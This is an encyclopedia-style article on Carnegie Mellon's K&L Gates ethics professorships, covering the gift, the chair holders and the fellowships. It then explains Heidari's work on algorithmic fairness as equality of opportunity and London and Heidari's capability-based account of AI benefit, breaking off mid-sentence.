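# The K&amp;L Gates Career Development Professorship in Ethics and Computational Technologies at Carnegie Mellon

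## The gift, the two chairs and the people who have held them

The K&L Gates Career Development Professorship in Ethics and Computational Technologies is an endowed chair at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its holder studies the ethical questions raised by artificial intelligence and other computing technologies. The law firm K&L Gates paid for the chair with a $10 million gift in 2016 that also endowed a senior chair in the same subject. Molly Wright Steenson, a designer and historian of architecture, became the first holder of the junior chair in 2018. Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist, followed in 2023. The senior chair went first to the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh and then to the philosopher Alex John London.

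An endowed chair is a professorship that a university supports with the income from an invested gift. The university keeps the capital, so the chair can pass from one holder to the next. A career development professorship is an endowed chair for a faculty member at an earlier stage of their career. Carnegie Mellon University's *Professorships and University Professors* describes such chairs as support for "junior faculty seeking tenure", tenure being a permanent academic post. A dean or associate dean nominates the holder, and the provost, the chief academic officer, must approve the choice in writing. The guide sets no term for career development chairs and has nothing on renewal, although it has a rule that deanships last as long as the dean does and gives a usual length for visiting chairs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Institutional Chairs* (2017), the policy for chairs that the university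 endows from its own money, has no rule on the term or renewal of career development chairs either.

Heidari and London use a few technical terms in their research. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when a model's predictions or decisions, such as rejecting a loan application, are just to the people or groups affected. Responsible AI is work on building, using and governing AI systems in ways that respect the people they affect. Sociotechnical evaluation means judging an AI system together with the people, institutions and setting in which it operates. For example, a test of a hospital's warning system would also cover how nurses respond to the warnings.

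### A law firm's gift

The firm and the university announced the gift on 1 November 2016, in Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016). Most of the money was for research and education on the ethics and policy of AI and other computing technologies. The gift covered:

- one endowed chair for a senior faculty member and one for a junior faculty member;
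- three Presidential Fellowships for doctoral students working on ethics and computing;
- an international conference every two years, for researchers, policymakers and the public;
- a scholarship fund for undergraduates and a yearly prize for a graduating student.

The announcement gave no breakdown of the $10 million among these uses. The undergraduate awards have little to do with computing. The $5,000 prize goes to a student who has inspired others to love learning, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet Our Team of Experts and Honorees* lists a biology major as the 2023 winner. The terms of the gift mention only funds, posts and events, although the headline of The New York Times' *New Research Center to Explore Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests an institute. CMU now runs the chairs, fellowships and conferences together as the K&L Gates Initiative.

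K&L Gates had been CMU's lawyer for years before it became a donor. In March 2009 CMU sued the chipmaker Marvell over algorithms that José Moura, a CMU professor of engineering, and his doctoral student Aleksandar Kavčić had developed in the 1990s. WESA's *CMU Settles Patent Lawsuit for 750M to Be Shared With Inventors* (2016) explains that the algorithms let a device pick out digital data from the noise on ever smaller storage media. K&L Gates took the case to trial, and in December 2012 a jury awarded CMU $1.169 billion, according to Pittsburgh Business Times' *A Winning Strategy* (2016). Marvell appealed, and in February 2016 the two sides announced a $750 million settlement (Marvell, 2016). CMU expected to keep about $250 million after legal costs and the inventors' share.

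The gift came less than nine months later. Rubino, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, linked the two events and put the firm's fees from the case at $210 million. If that figure is right, the gift was a little under five per cent of those fees.

Tim Hinchliffe, editor of The Sociable, distrusted the arrangement from the start. In *Lawyers ‘give’ Carnegie Mellon $10M for Artificial Intelligence ethics research*, he asked what the firm wanted and whom the research would benefit. He suspected that K&L Gates hoped to influence policy through the conference and perhaps to become the leading legal authority on AI. He also expected the discussions to take place in private, with the public hearing of them only once policy was settled. He offered no evidence for any of this, and the last point has not held up, since Carnegie Mellon University's *Events & Community Engagement* links to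 recordings of the 2018, 2023 and 2025 conferences. His question about motive is still fair, because a law firm with a public policy practice can expect work from AI regulation.

K&L Gates describes itself as a collaborator in hosting the conferences, and its people have spoken at them. David Lehman, the partner who had overseen the firm's work for CMU for more than a decade, helped open the 2023 meeting. Mike Doyle, a former member of Congress who advises the firm on government affairs, sat on that year's governance panel, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Schedule of Events*. Snyder reports in *Experts Tackle Generative AI Ethics and Governance at 2025 K&L Gates–CMU Conference* that Doyle moderated the 2025 panel on government policy and that the firm's director of practice innovation talked about lawyers' duties when they use generative AI.

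Deans and the provost decide who holds the chairs, and CMU's published rules give donors no part in the choice. Carnegie Mellon University's *2025 K&L Gates Presidential Fellowship Recipients Announced* (2025) describes a selection committee of faculty from across the university, chaired by London and Heidari. Nobody from the firm was on it. K&L Gates has some say in who appears on a stage, but no evidence has come to light that it has steered an appointment, a research question or a result. Those worried about commercial money might look first at Heidari's other funders. West Virginia University's *Hoda Heidari* lists Meta, J. P. Morgan, the accounting firm PwC and a National Science Foundation programme run with Amazon among them. Several of these companies build AI systems, and so have a more direct stake in research on AI risk than a law firm.

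### Steenson and Nourbakhsh

Carnegie Mellon University (2018) announced the first two holders on 3 April 2018 and gave them the chairs at the first K&L Gates conference a week later. Steenson had worked on the web since 1994, for design studios, consultancies and large companies, and held a doctorate in architecture from Princeton. She taught at the University of Wisconsin-Madison before joining CMU's School of Design in 2015.

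Her research deals with the history that AI shares with architecture and design. *Architectural Intelligence* (2017), her best-known book, follows four men who trained as architects and took up computing or its ideas from the 1960s on. Christopher Alexander treated a design problem as a set of conflicting requirements, and used a computer to sort them into clusters that a designer could handle one at a time. Richard Saul Wumran popularised "information architecture", which means arranging information so that people can find their way through it. Cedric Price planned a retreat in Florida made of movable units with electronics inside. A program was to propose new layouts if visitors went too long without changing the old one. Nicholas Negroponte led a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that wanted a machine to work as the architect's partner, and that later grew into the MIT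 Media Lab.

This work bears only indirectly on ethics. Steenson traces the origins of the habits of interactive computing and finds that designers had a larger part in them than histories of computer science usually allow. Her history is useful to anyone asking who decides how a machine should respond to its user, but it offers no theory of fairness or harm. Her next book, *Bauhaus Futures* (2019), edited with Laura Forlano and Mike Ananny, is also about design. At the 2018 conference she sat on the panel about agency and empowerment, which discussed whether computing widens or narrows people's power to shape their own lives. *Architectural Intelligence* came out the year before, so it cannot be credited to the chair. Administration took up much of her time as holder. She became senior associate dean for research in the College of Fine Arts in 2018 and vice provost for faculty, a university-wide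 post, in July 2021. CMU's provost, Garrett (2021), listed the K&L Gates title among her positions at the time in *Announcing the New Vice Provost for Faculty*.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Vice Provost for Faculty Announcement and Search* (2023) told faculty in March that Steenson would step down on 9 June to run the American Swedish Institute, a museum and cultural centre in Minneapolis. The institute still used her K&L Gates title when it announced the hire, and described her as tenured. By 1 November, CMU was celebrating Heidari as the holder. Steenson therefore most likely gave up the chair when she moved, although the *bio* on her website lists her as a member of the CMU faculty until 2025. She had also kept the title after getting tenure, so in practice a chair for "junior faculty seeking tenure" does not lapse when the holder gets tenure.

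Nourbakhsh came to the senior chair from robotics. He had been at CMU since 1997, apart from a leave in 2004 to lead the robotics group at NASA's Ames Research Center. His laboratory, the CREATE Lab, builds technology with schools and neighbourhoods. Carnegie Mellon University's *Illah Nourbakhsh* lists several of its projects, including Arts and Bots, in which middle-school pupils combine art with robotics, and Message from Me, which preschool children use to send their parents messages about their day. He calls the aim human-robot collaboration for learning. Success is measured by what people learn, and the robot's performance is a means to that. The lab uses participatory design, in which the people who will live with a device help decide what it does. With Jennifer Keating, who teaches in an English department, he wrote *AI and Humanity* (2020), a textbook that draws on the humanities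 and computer science to examine how AI affects society.

Nourbakhsh had probably given up the chair by June 2023, when the conference programme listed him simply as a professor of robotics. He still had the title in Carnegie Mellon University's *2021 Dietrich College Year in Review*, which reported that he was heading the university's new Center for Shared Prosperity. An undated profile, the Council of Independent Colleges' *Illah R. Nourbakhsh*, still calls him the K&L Gates Professor, but it is out of date, because Simon & Schuster's *Illah Nourbakhsh* puts the title in the past tense and CMU now lists him as Kavčić-Moura Professor of Robotics. That chair is named after the two inventors whose patents K&L Gates had defended. He seems to have exchanged one endowed chair for the other, though CMU has given no reason.

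### Heidari and London

Carnegie Mellon University honoured the second pair at a ceremony on 1 November 2023. The appointments may have been made somewhat earlier, though neither of them yet had the title in the programme for the June conference. London had taught philosophy at CMU since 2000 and had held another endowed chair, the Clara L. West professorship, since 2016. He works mainly on the ethics of medical research, the subject of his book *For the Common Good* (2022), and sits on the World Health Organization's expert group on the ethics of AI.

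Heidari took her doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania. She then spent two years at ETH Zürich and some time at Cornell, working on fairness and on explaining models' decisions, according to the University of Illinois' *Hoda Heidari*. Her best-known papers treat algorithmic fairness as a question of equal opportunity. More recently she has worked on measuring the risks and benefits of general-purpose AI. Both professors still held their chairs in early December 2026, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics in Computational Technologies* still listed Heidari as an assistant professor, the rank that career development chairs are meant to support.

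### Did the chairs change the faculty?

In 2016 CMU and K&L Gates promised that the gift would "create new faculty positions". If that meant bringing new people to Pittsburgh, it has not happened, because every holder so far already worked at CMU when appointed.

| Chair | Holder | Field | At CMU since | Named or honoured | Left the chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Steenson | Design, history of architecture | 2015 | April 2018 | Between March and November 2023 |
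| Senior | Nourbakhsh | Robotics | 1997 | April 2018 | Probably between 2021 and June 2023 |
| Junior | Heidari | Machine learning | April 2022 or earlier | November 2023 | Still holds it |
| Senior | London | Philosophy | 2000 | November 2023 | Still holds it |

On a more generous reading, the gift may have helped CMU keep someone another university wanted to hire, since CMU gives retention as one purpose of its professorships. It may also have covered part of an existing salary and freed money for a hire elsewhere. CMU has published nothing to confirm either. Heidari is the only one of the four who arrived after the gift, and Steenson held the junior chair when Heidari arrived.

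The disciplines did change. The first pair made things or wrote about people who made things, while the second pair works on criteria for fair decisions or for ethical research on new technologies. Heidari belongs to both the Machine Learning Department and the Software and Societal Systems Department, with affiliations in human-computer interaction, public policy and security. This breadth predates her appointment to the chair. In April 2022 she was already an assistant professor in machine learning and in the Institute for Software Research, according to a university news item that ExpertFile reproduces.

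That news item also covers the Responsible AI Initiative, a university-wide programme based at CMU's Block Center for Technology and Society. Heidari founded it with colleagues and led it with Jodi Forlizzi, who works on human-computer interaction, and Rayid Ghani, who works on machine learning and public policy. She stayed until 2025. The programme had been running for more than a year before the 2023 ceremony, so Heidari was already organising work on responsible AI at CMU when she received the chair. The position added a partnership with London, who runs the K&L Gates Initiative with her. The two have written together on when an AI system benefits a person, and in 2024 their initiative held a workshop on red-teaming, the organised effort to make a system fail or misbehave.

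The gift's clearest effect on who works at CMU is among doctoral students. Simmons and Mattera (2018) introduced the first four fellows in *Experts Discuss Ethical, Social and Policy Issues of Artificial Intelligence*. Later lists, including Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates Presidential Fellows Bios* and *Three Carnegie Mellon Students Named the 2025-2026 K&L Gates Initiative Presidential Fellows* (2025), bring the total to 25 names. The university's records are inconsistent. In June 2023 it counted eleven fellows since 2016, which leaves out the first four, and it has published two different sets of names for 2024-25.

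Of the 25, ten were in the School of Computer Science and six in engineering. The college of humanities and social sciences had five, only two of them in philosophy, and the rest came from public policy and business. None came from the School of Design, even while Steenson held the junior chair. Their topics range widely:

- Sanghamitra Dutta worked out how to measure the part of a model's bias that legitimate job requirements cannot explain, an idea she took from discrimination law.
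- Maggie Oates used immersive theatre to find out how people feel about technologies that do not exist yet.
- Anna Kawakami studies decision-making algorithms in social services.
- Veronica Muriga designs emergency communication over satellite for rural areas.

The fellowship mostly funds ethics as engineers and computer scientists practise it, which may be why the programme was put at CMU.

The conferences have been less regular than planned. After the first, in April 2018, CMU promised one every two years, alternating between Pittsburgh and other cities around the world. The next general conference came in June 2023, after a series of public online talks in 2020 and 2021. Others followed in March 2025 and November 2026, along with a smaller meeting on clinical trials in Cambridge, England, in April 2025.

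Their subject has narrowed too. The programme for 2018, Carnegie Mellon University's *Schedule of Events*, had sessions on equity, trust, governance and agency across all of computing, with journalists and an economist among the speakers. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft gave the main lecture and argued that there is an ethical duty to use AI where it can save lives. The programme for 5 November 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, covered only health care, London's field. The keynote speaker was John Halamka, who runs the Mayo Clinic's digital platform, and the other speakers included bioethicists, a radiologist and the editor of the medical journal *JAMA*. The organisers asked where medical AI had delivered value and where it had fallen short, and noted that inflated expectations had put the quality of some research in doubt.

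## Algorithmic fairness as equality of opportunity

Researchers have proposed many statistical tests of whether a model treats groups fairly, and a model can pass one test while failing another. While at ETH Zürich, Heidari worked with Michele Loi, Krishna Gummadi and Andreas Krause on the moral assumptions behind the common tests. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, by Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (preprint 2018, formally published 2019), starts from equality of opportunity, the view that people may end up in unequal positions as long as they compete for them on fair terms.

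Philosophers disagree about what fair terms are. Formal equality of opportunity requires an employer to judge applicants on relevant qualifications and ignore traits such as race and gender. For a model, this amounts to deleting those traits from its data. A hiring model could meet this standard and still reject most women if prejudice had kept women out of the education the job requires. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires a fair chance to gain the qualifications. The framework covers two versions of it, one from the philosopher John Rawls and a luck egalitarian version that follows the economist John Roemer and tries to remove the effects of bad luck on people's prospects.

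### Effort, circumstance and advantage

Economists who model equality of opportunity divide the causes of a person's position into circumstance and effort. "Effort" here is a technical term for everything that society may hold the person accountable for, which can include talent. Heidari and colleagues divide the features in a model's data in the same way. Education and experience might be accountability features in a salary decision. Race and gender would be arbitrary features, and so might a postcode. The framework then uses three quantities:

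- actual utility, *a*, is what a person gets as a result of the model's prediction;
- effort-based utility, *d*, is what the person should get on their accountability features alone;
- advantage, *u* = *a* − *d*, is the difference between them.

Suppose an employee's education and experience merit a salary worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model sets a salary worth 0.7, the employee has an advantage of 0.1, and at 0.5 the advantage is −0.1. If a model gave everyone exactly what they merited, everyone's advantage would be zero. Real models make errors, some helpful to the person and some harmful, and the framework addresses how those errors are distributed among people.

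The Rawlsian condition compares people with the same effort-based utility. Their chances of each level of advantage must not depend on their arbitrary features, *z*. If *F* is the distribution of advantage, then for every *d* and any two values *z* and *z*′:

*F*(*u* | *z*, *d*) = *F*(*u* | *z*′, *d*)

This makes sense only if neither circumstance nor the model affects *d*. Roemer thought that circumstance often does affect effort, since a person from a poor family may find it harder to stay in school. He therefore measured effort by a person's rank, π, among people in the same circumstances. The luck egalitarian condition replaces *d* with that rank:

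*F*(*u* | *z*, π) = *F*(*u* | *z*′, π)

An example with four job applicants shows how the Rawlsian and luck egalitarian conditions differ. Years of education count as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian condition gives Alice and Bob the same prospects because they have the same education. The luck egalitarian condition gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, since each ranks first within their gender, and Bob the same prospects as Anna. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice despite having the same education. People who think that women face more obstacles to education may accept this result, but those who think applicants should be judged on their records alone will not.

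### The moral assumptions behind four fairness tests

The common tests are simplest to apply to a model whose output is yes or no. Let *Y* be the true label, for example 1 if an applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and let *Ŷ* be the model's prediction. Heidari and colleagues show that each of four tests follows from equality of opportunity under particular assumptions about *a* and *d*.

| Test | What must be equal across groups | *a* | *d* | Version |
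|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of people with a positive prediction | *Ŷ* | The same for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Equality of odds | False positive and false negative rates | *Ŷ* | *Y* | Rawlsian |
| Equality of accuracy | Average squared error | (*Ŷ* − *Y*)² | The same for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | Share of positive predictions, and of negative ones, that are correct | *Y* | *Ŷ* | Luck egalitarian |

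The proof for equality of odds is short. Assume that people benefit from a positive prediction, so *a* = *Ŷ*, and that they deserve whatever their true label indicates, so *d* = *Y*. Advantage is then *Ŷ* − *Y*. The Rawlsian condition requires that, for people with the same label *y*, the chance of an advantage no greater than any level *t* is the same whatever their arbitrary features:

P(*Ŷ* − *Y* ≤ *t* | *z*, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* − *Y* ≤ *t* | *z*′, *Y* = *y*)

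Since *Y* equals *y*, the inequality is the same as *Ŷ* ≤ *t* + *y*. The prediction can only be 0 or 1, so the equation holds for every *t* exactly when the chance of a positive prediction is the same for *z* and *z*′. For *y* = 1, this means that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in every group, and for *y* = 0, that unqualified people have the same chance in every group. Together these two requirements are equality of odds.

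This moral justification for equality of odds depends on the assumption that *d* = *Y*, which treats all people with the same label as equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that labels may carry the effects of past injustice. If an employer labels as "qualified" only the people whom a prejudiced manager promoted, a model can satisfy equality of odds and still reproduce the manager's prejudice.

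Statistical parity assumes that everyone deserves the positive decision equally. Equality of accuracy has a more basic fault, because it counts an error in a person's favour the same as an error against them. For example, it does not distinguish an overpaid employee from an underpaid one.

Predictive value parity needs the strangest assumptions. It assumes that the prediction determines what people deserve and that the true outcome is what benefits or harms them. Drink-driving law resembles the first assumption, since it punishes all drunk drivers for the risk they create, although only some of them crash. Heidari and colleagues imagine a case that fits both assumptions, an online course with a hard oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to try again, so the result matters to them. A model predicts whether they will pass from their study habits, for which they are responsible. Students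 whom the model expects to pass should then be equally likely to pass, whatever their race. The case is coherent, but the effort needed to construct it suggests that few real decisions meet both assumptions.

The proof for predictive value parity also relies on a simplification. Roemer ranks everyone within each group, but the proof uses only two ranks, one for a positive prediction and one for a negative. If a model accepts the top half of one group and the top third of another, a person at the 60th percentile is accepted in the first group and rejected in the second. The link to Roemer is therefore looser than the link between equality of odds and Rawls.

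### Why the tests conflict

Take two groups of 100 applicants. Group 1 has 50 qualified members and group 2 has 20. In both groups a model accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| All applicants accepted | 50 | 32 |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 80% | 50% |
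| Wrong decisions | 20 | 20 |

Equality of odds holds because qualified applicants have the same chance of being accepted in both groups, as do unqualified applicants. Equality of accuracy also holds, with 20 wrong decisions in each group. In group 1, the model wrongly accepts 10 unqualified applicants and wrongly rejects 10 qualified ones, while in group 2 it wrongly accepts 16 and wrongly rejects 4. Statistical parity fails because the model accepts 50 applicants from group 1 and 32 from group 2. Predictive value parity also fails because four in five of the accepted applicants from group 1 are qualified, compared with only half of those from group 2.

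The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of each group that is qualified. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, written at CMU's Heinz College, gave the relation:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, FPR the share of unqualified people accepted, FNR the share of qualified people rejected, and PPV the share of accepted people who are qualified. The right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group 1 and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group 2. To raise PPV in group 2 to 80% while still accepting 16 qualified people, the model would have to accept four unqualified people instead of 16, which would lower the group's FPR to 5%. An unqualified applicant in group 1 would then be four times as likely to be accepted as one in group 2.

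Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova reanalysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, so a tool that was equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

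Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three fairness conditions. A score of 0.3, for example, should mean a 30% chance in each group. People who turn out positive should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those two cases. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's.

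Heidari and colleagues interpret these results as a conflict between moral assumptions. Equality of odds uses the true label as the measure of what people deserve, while predictive value parity uses the prediction. They argue that at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in most settings, so there is often no moral reason to satisfy both tests.

This helps more where people agree about what individuals deserve than in disputes where they don't, such as the one over COMPAS. Northpointe's test would fit the framework only if defendants deserved treatment according to their predicted risk, and if reoffending, rather than detention, harmed them. The second assumption is hard to defend when the score affects bail. ProPublica's test looks better on that point, but it ties what defendants deserve to crimes they have not yet committed. The framework identifies the assumptions each side has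 to defend, and in this case both sides' assumptions are hard to defend.

### The experiment on crime data

The four tests apply to yes-or-no predictions. For models that predict a quantity, Heidari and colleagues proposed measuring the average utility of the worst-off group. They would choose the model that maximizes this while keeping overall error below a set limit. They reason that a disadvantaged group may care more about how well it does than about the size of the gap between groups, which a model can close by making everyone worse off.

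They tested this on data about 1,994 communities in the United States, with 101 features for each, such as average family income and the number of police officers per head. A linear regression predicted the rate of violent crime, on a reversed scale so that higher numbers meant less crime. Communities where more than half the residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian formed one group, and the rest formed the other. They compared their approach with an earlier method that reduces group differences in how far the model predicts too high or too low. These differences are the counterpart of unequal false positive and false negative rates.

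The earlier method quickly brought the differences close to zero but left the worst-off group with very low average utility. Under the new method, the differences grew as the researchers allowed more error, and the worst-off group's utility rose. Heidari and colleagues concluded that using a fairness measure where its moral assumptions don't hold can have "devastating" consequences for the disadvantaged.

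The experiment is too artificial to justify such a strong word. The researchers acknowledge that they made up the utility functions, and their method does well on the same quantity it is designed to maximise. The functions also give odd results. Where the actual and predicted values are both 0.5, a mostly white community has a utility of 0.875 and a mostly non-white one has 2.25. The measure takes the group with the lower average, so the "disadvantaged group" in the results need not be the minority communities. The experiment does make the modest but useful point that equal errors do not always go with good outcomes.

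### Objections and revisions

The framework takes the division between accountability and arbitrary features as given, which is the hardest part of the problem. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about, for example, whether talent should count. Heidari and colleagues reply that computer scientists have no special authority on this question. They leave it to the people affected and to experts in the relevant field, and cite Roemer's proposal that societies decide it democratically. They add that disagreement does not make every test equally acceptable in a given setting. This reply is reasonable, but it means the framework cannot settle a dispute by itself.

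Effort-based utility is also difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a person deserves, so the framework assumes a function that estimates *d* from the data. The measure based on the worst-off group avoids this problem because it compares the average utility of groups and doesn't need *d* for individuals. Someone must still choose the utility function, however, and the crime experiment shows how much depends on that choice.

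Loi and Heidari later revised the framework with the philosopher Anders Herlitz. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (2024) replaces accountability with a "justifier", which is anything that justifies unequal outcomes, including need as well as responsibility or merit. People with the same justifier must have the same expected benefit or harm, regardless of their race, gender or other socially salient group. Differences due to other kinds of luck may remain. A procedure that happens to favour people born on even dates may be unjust to the others without being unfair in this sense.

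Their main example is a city that gives cash to families to keep children in school. If likely dropouts should get the money, the justifier is the true label and the benefit is the decision, so the principle amounts to equality of odds. An uncomfortable side effect is that, if Black children are more likely to drop out, those refused the cash will be at greater risk than white children refused it. The authors accept this because, they argue, any choice between the tests will violate some intuition. To support predictive value parity, they had to imagine a company that advises amateur racing drivers on their risk of a fatal crash, along with a moral theory they call "somewhat unusual".

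Loi and colleagues first posted this work in September 2019, months after the original framework was published. The original framework presented the two tests as special cases of one ideal, each suited to some settings. Loi and colleagues are more cautious. They treat the principle as necessary but not sufficient for fairness, and they accept that there may be few settings in which it supports using either test.

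In *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, Baumann and Heitz (2022) extended the revised principle to statistical parity, which applies when nothing justifies unequal treatment. They also allowed for cases where only some people have a claim. For example, a bank might owe equal chances only to applicants who would repay a loan. The test is then weaker than equality of odds because it compares only those applicants. They also noted that subtracting *d* makes no difference when comparing people who deserve the same, because it lowers each person's benefit by the same amount. The revised principle can therefore use actual benefit alone. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, they and Teresa Scantamburlo argued that fairness concerns the effects of decisions, and that a prediction is neither fair nor unfair until someone acts on it.

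### Opportunity across generations

All of these tests assess a model at a single moment. A university place or a job also changes what the recipient's children can achieve. In *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, Heidari and Kleinberg (2021) studied how to distribute such opportunities over many generations. Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, co-authored the impossibility theorem for risk scores.

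Heidari and Kleinberg (2022), in an extended abstract of the same title, describe a society with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Everyone has an ability *x* between 0 and 1, distributed the same way in both groups. Society can offer an opportunity to a fraction α of the population. A disadvantaged person who receives it succeeds with probability σ*x*, and an advantaged person with probability σ*x* + τ, where τ is the added chance of success that comes with status. Disadvantaged people who succeed move into the advantaged group, and their children start there. Society wants only to maximise the number of successes over all generations. It weights each generation's successes at a fraction γ of the previous generation's, so a high γ means a patient society.

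If society considered only the current generation, it would apply the same cut-off to everyone's chance of success. This favours the advantaged, who can reach the cut-off with less ability. When later generations also count, the best policy often sets a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group.

Suppose σ is 0.6 and τ is 0.2. A disadvantaged applicant with ability 0.7 has a 42% chance of success, and an advantaged applicant with ability 0.4 has a 44% chance. Choosing the disadvantaged applicant lowers the expected number of successes now by 0.02, but it also creates a 42% chance that the applicant's child will have the head start of 0.2. If the child would get the opportunity in either case and γ is 0.9, the expected gain in the next generation is 0.42 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.076, which is more than the loss even before counting grandchildren.

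In some cases the best policy favours disadvantaged applicants until their group has shrunk to a certain size, and then applies equal cut-offs. In others the preference continues in every generation and the disadvantaged group dwindles towards nothing. The preference is more likely to last when opportunities are plentiful and the head start is small, because society can then include able disadvantaged people without lowering the cut-off far. It is also more likely to last when society is patient, though that patience need not be infinite.

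In the basic model, the preference weakens steadily as the disadvantaged group shrinks. Heidari and Kleinberg also let people change status for reasons unrelated to the opportunity. When they made these changes more likely in one group than in the other, the pattern became irregular, and they could solve the model only by computer.

In this model, favouring disadvantaged applicants can raise society's total achievement, even when society's goal gives no weight to equality. This counters the view that helping the disadvantaged must lower the total. The argument has a weakness as a defence of fairness, because the case for the preference depends on how much it adds to total achievement. A society that puts less weight on the future, or has fewer places to offer, may have reason to end the preference while a disadvantaged group remains. The policy also does not aim to give applicants of equal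 ability equal chances. That would require a cut-off exactly τ lower for disadvantaged applicants, which society's goal does not guarantee.

The model has only one opportunity, and α, σ, τ and γ never change. In the model, a person who has just risen performs as well as someone whose family has been advantaged for generations. Parents do not choose how much to spend on their children, although that choice is central to earlier economic work on mobility. The model also omits discrimination by race or gender, so its results apply to class-based preferences and not to race-based affirmative action. Heidari and Kleinberg use the model to show that a class-based preference can arise from purely practical aims, and it would be a mistake to take admissions targets from it.

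This paper almost certainly won Heidari her 2021 best paper award at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Carnegie Mellon lists the award on her profile without naming the paper, but the extended abstract appeared at a large AI conference in 2022, in a series reserved for the best papers of related conferences.

### Fairness research since then

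In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Heidari, Kleinberg and their co-authors reviewed the conference's output and found that quantitative work on fairness had crowded out discussion of AI policy and governance. Heidari's own work has since moved towards policy and governance. Her biography at West Virginia University gives a robust system of AI governance as her overarching goal, and several of her 2025 papers deal with the adoption, regulation and testing of AI. Of her recent papers, the closest to her earlier work on moral judgement may be a 2026 conference paper on modelling how people make decisions so that AI systems can follow human values more closely (listed in ML Anthology's *Cousins, Cyrus*).

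Other researchers have continued to study fairness, often in systems already in use. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) treats fairness as something to check while a system is running, and cites an earlier paper by Heidari on the long-term effects of decision policies. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment agency, and *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) examines how lenders run fairness programmes that are older than most of the academic literature.

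## When an AI system benefits a person

Fairness tests compare how well people fare under a model's decisions, which assumes that someone has already worked out what is good for them. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) addresses that question. London and Heidari complain that roughly half of published AI ethics frameworks do not mention benefit, citing a 2019 survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena. Other frameworks mention it so loosely that a developer's profits could count, even if the product did nothing for its users. London and Heidari put benefit first because without it nothing justifies the cost of a system or the harms its developers cannot remove. In a 2024 Carnegie Mellon University article, London asked, "How many people bought an Alexa and don't use it anymore?"

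### Freedom as a set of options

The two authors build on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. This approach judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, rather than by what they own or how satisfied they feel. Two people with the same books are not equally able to read if one is losing her sight. Sen uses the term "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as reading or being well fed.

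London and Heidari's main example is an older adult with a smart assistant that helps with everyday tasks such as grocery shopping. Call her Ruth, and suppose her memory has begun to fail.

| Part of the model | Symbol | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Resources within reach | *X* | Her savings, groceries, the assistant if she can afford it |
| Personal characteristics | *c* | Her eyesight, her ability to read, her weakening memory |
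| Social conditions | *s* | Local shops and buses, customs about how older people live |
| Patterns of use | *F* | Ways to use her resources, such as following a meal plan |
| Functionings | *b* | Shopping, cooking and entertaining friends |

A resource *x* and a pattern of use *f* together produce a set of functionings, *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). Ruth's freedom, *Q*, contains every *b* that she could achieve:

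*Q* = {*b* : *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X*}

When Ruth makes a choice, she can pick *x* and *f* but has to take *c* and *s* as they are. London and Heidari added *s* to Sen's notation, which makes a practical difference. If Ruth cannot shop because the bus no longer runs, either an assistant that orders groceries or a new bus service would be a remedy, but a developer who looks only at resources would overlook the bus service.

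### Permissible and beneficial interactions

Some of the options in *Q* may be terrible, so London and Heidari add two ways of judging them, each tied to something people are entitled to.

The first uses Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others, play and control over one's surroundings. Everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each, whatever their idea of a good life. Let *k*(*b*) be the levels that option *b* gives Ruth, and let θ be the minimum levels. Her real freedom, *R*, contains the options in *Q* for which *k*(*b*) is at least θ on every capability.

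The second uses Ruth's own goals. The function *v*(*b*) scores an option on each goal in her life plan. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The set *M* contains the options in *Q* that no other available option beats. London and Heidari base *v* on a person's considered values and distinguish it from *u*, the passing preferences that people also act on.

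An interaction is anything that a person or an AI system does to change *X*, *c* or *s*. With a prime (′) for the sets after the interaction, it is morally permissible only if it meets both of these conditions:

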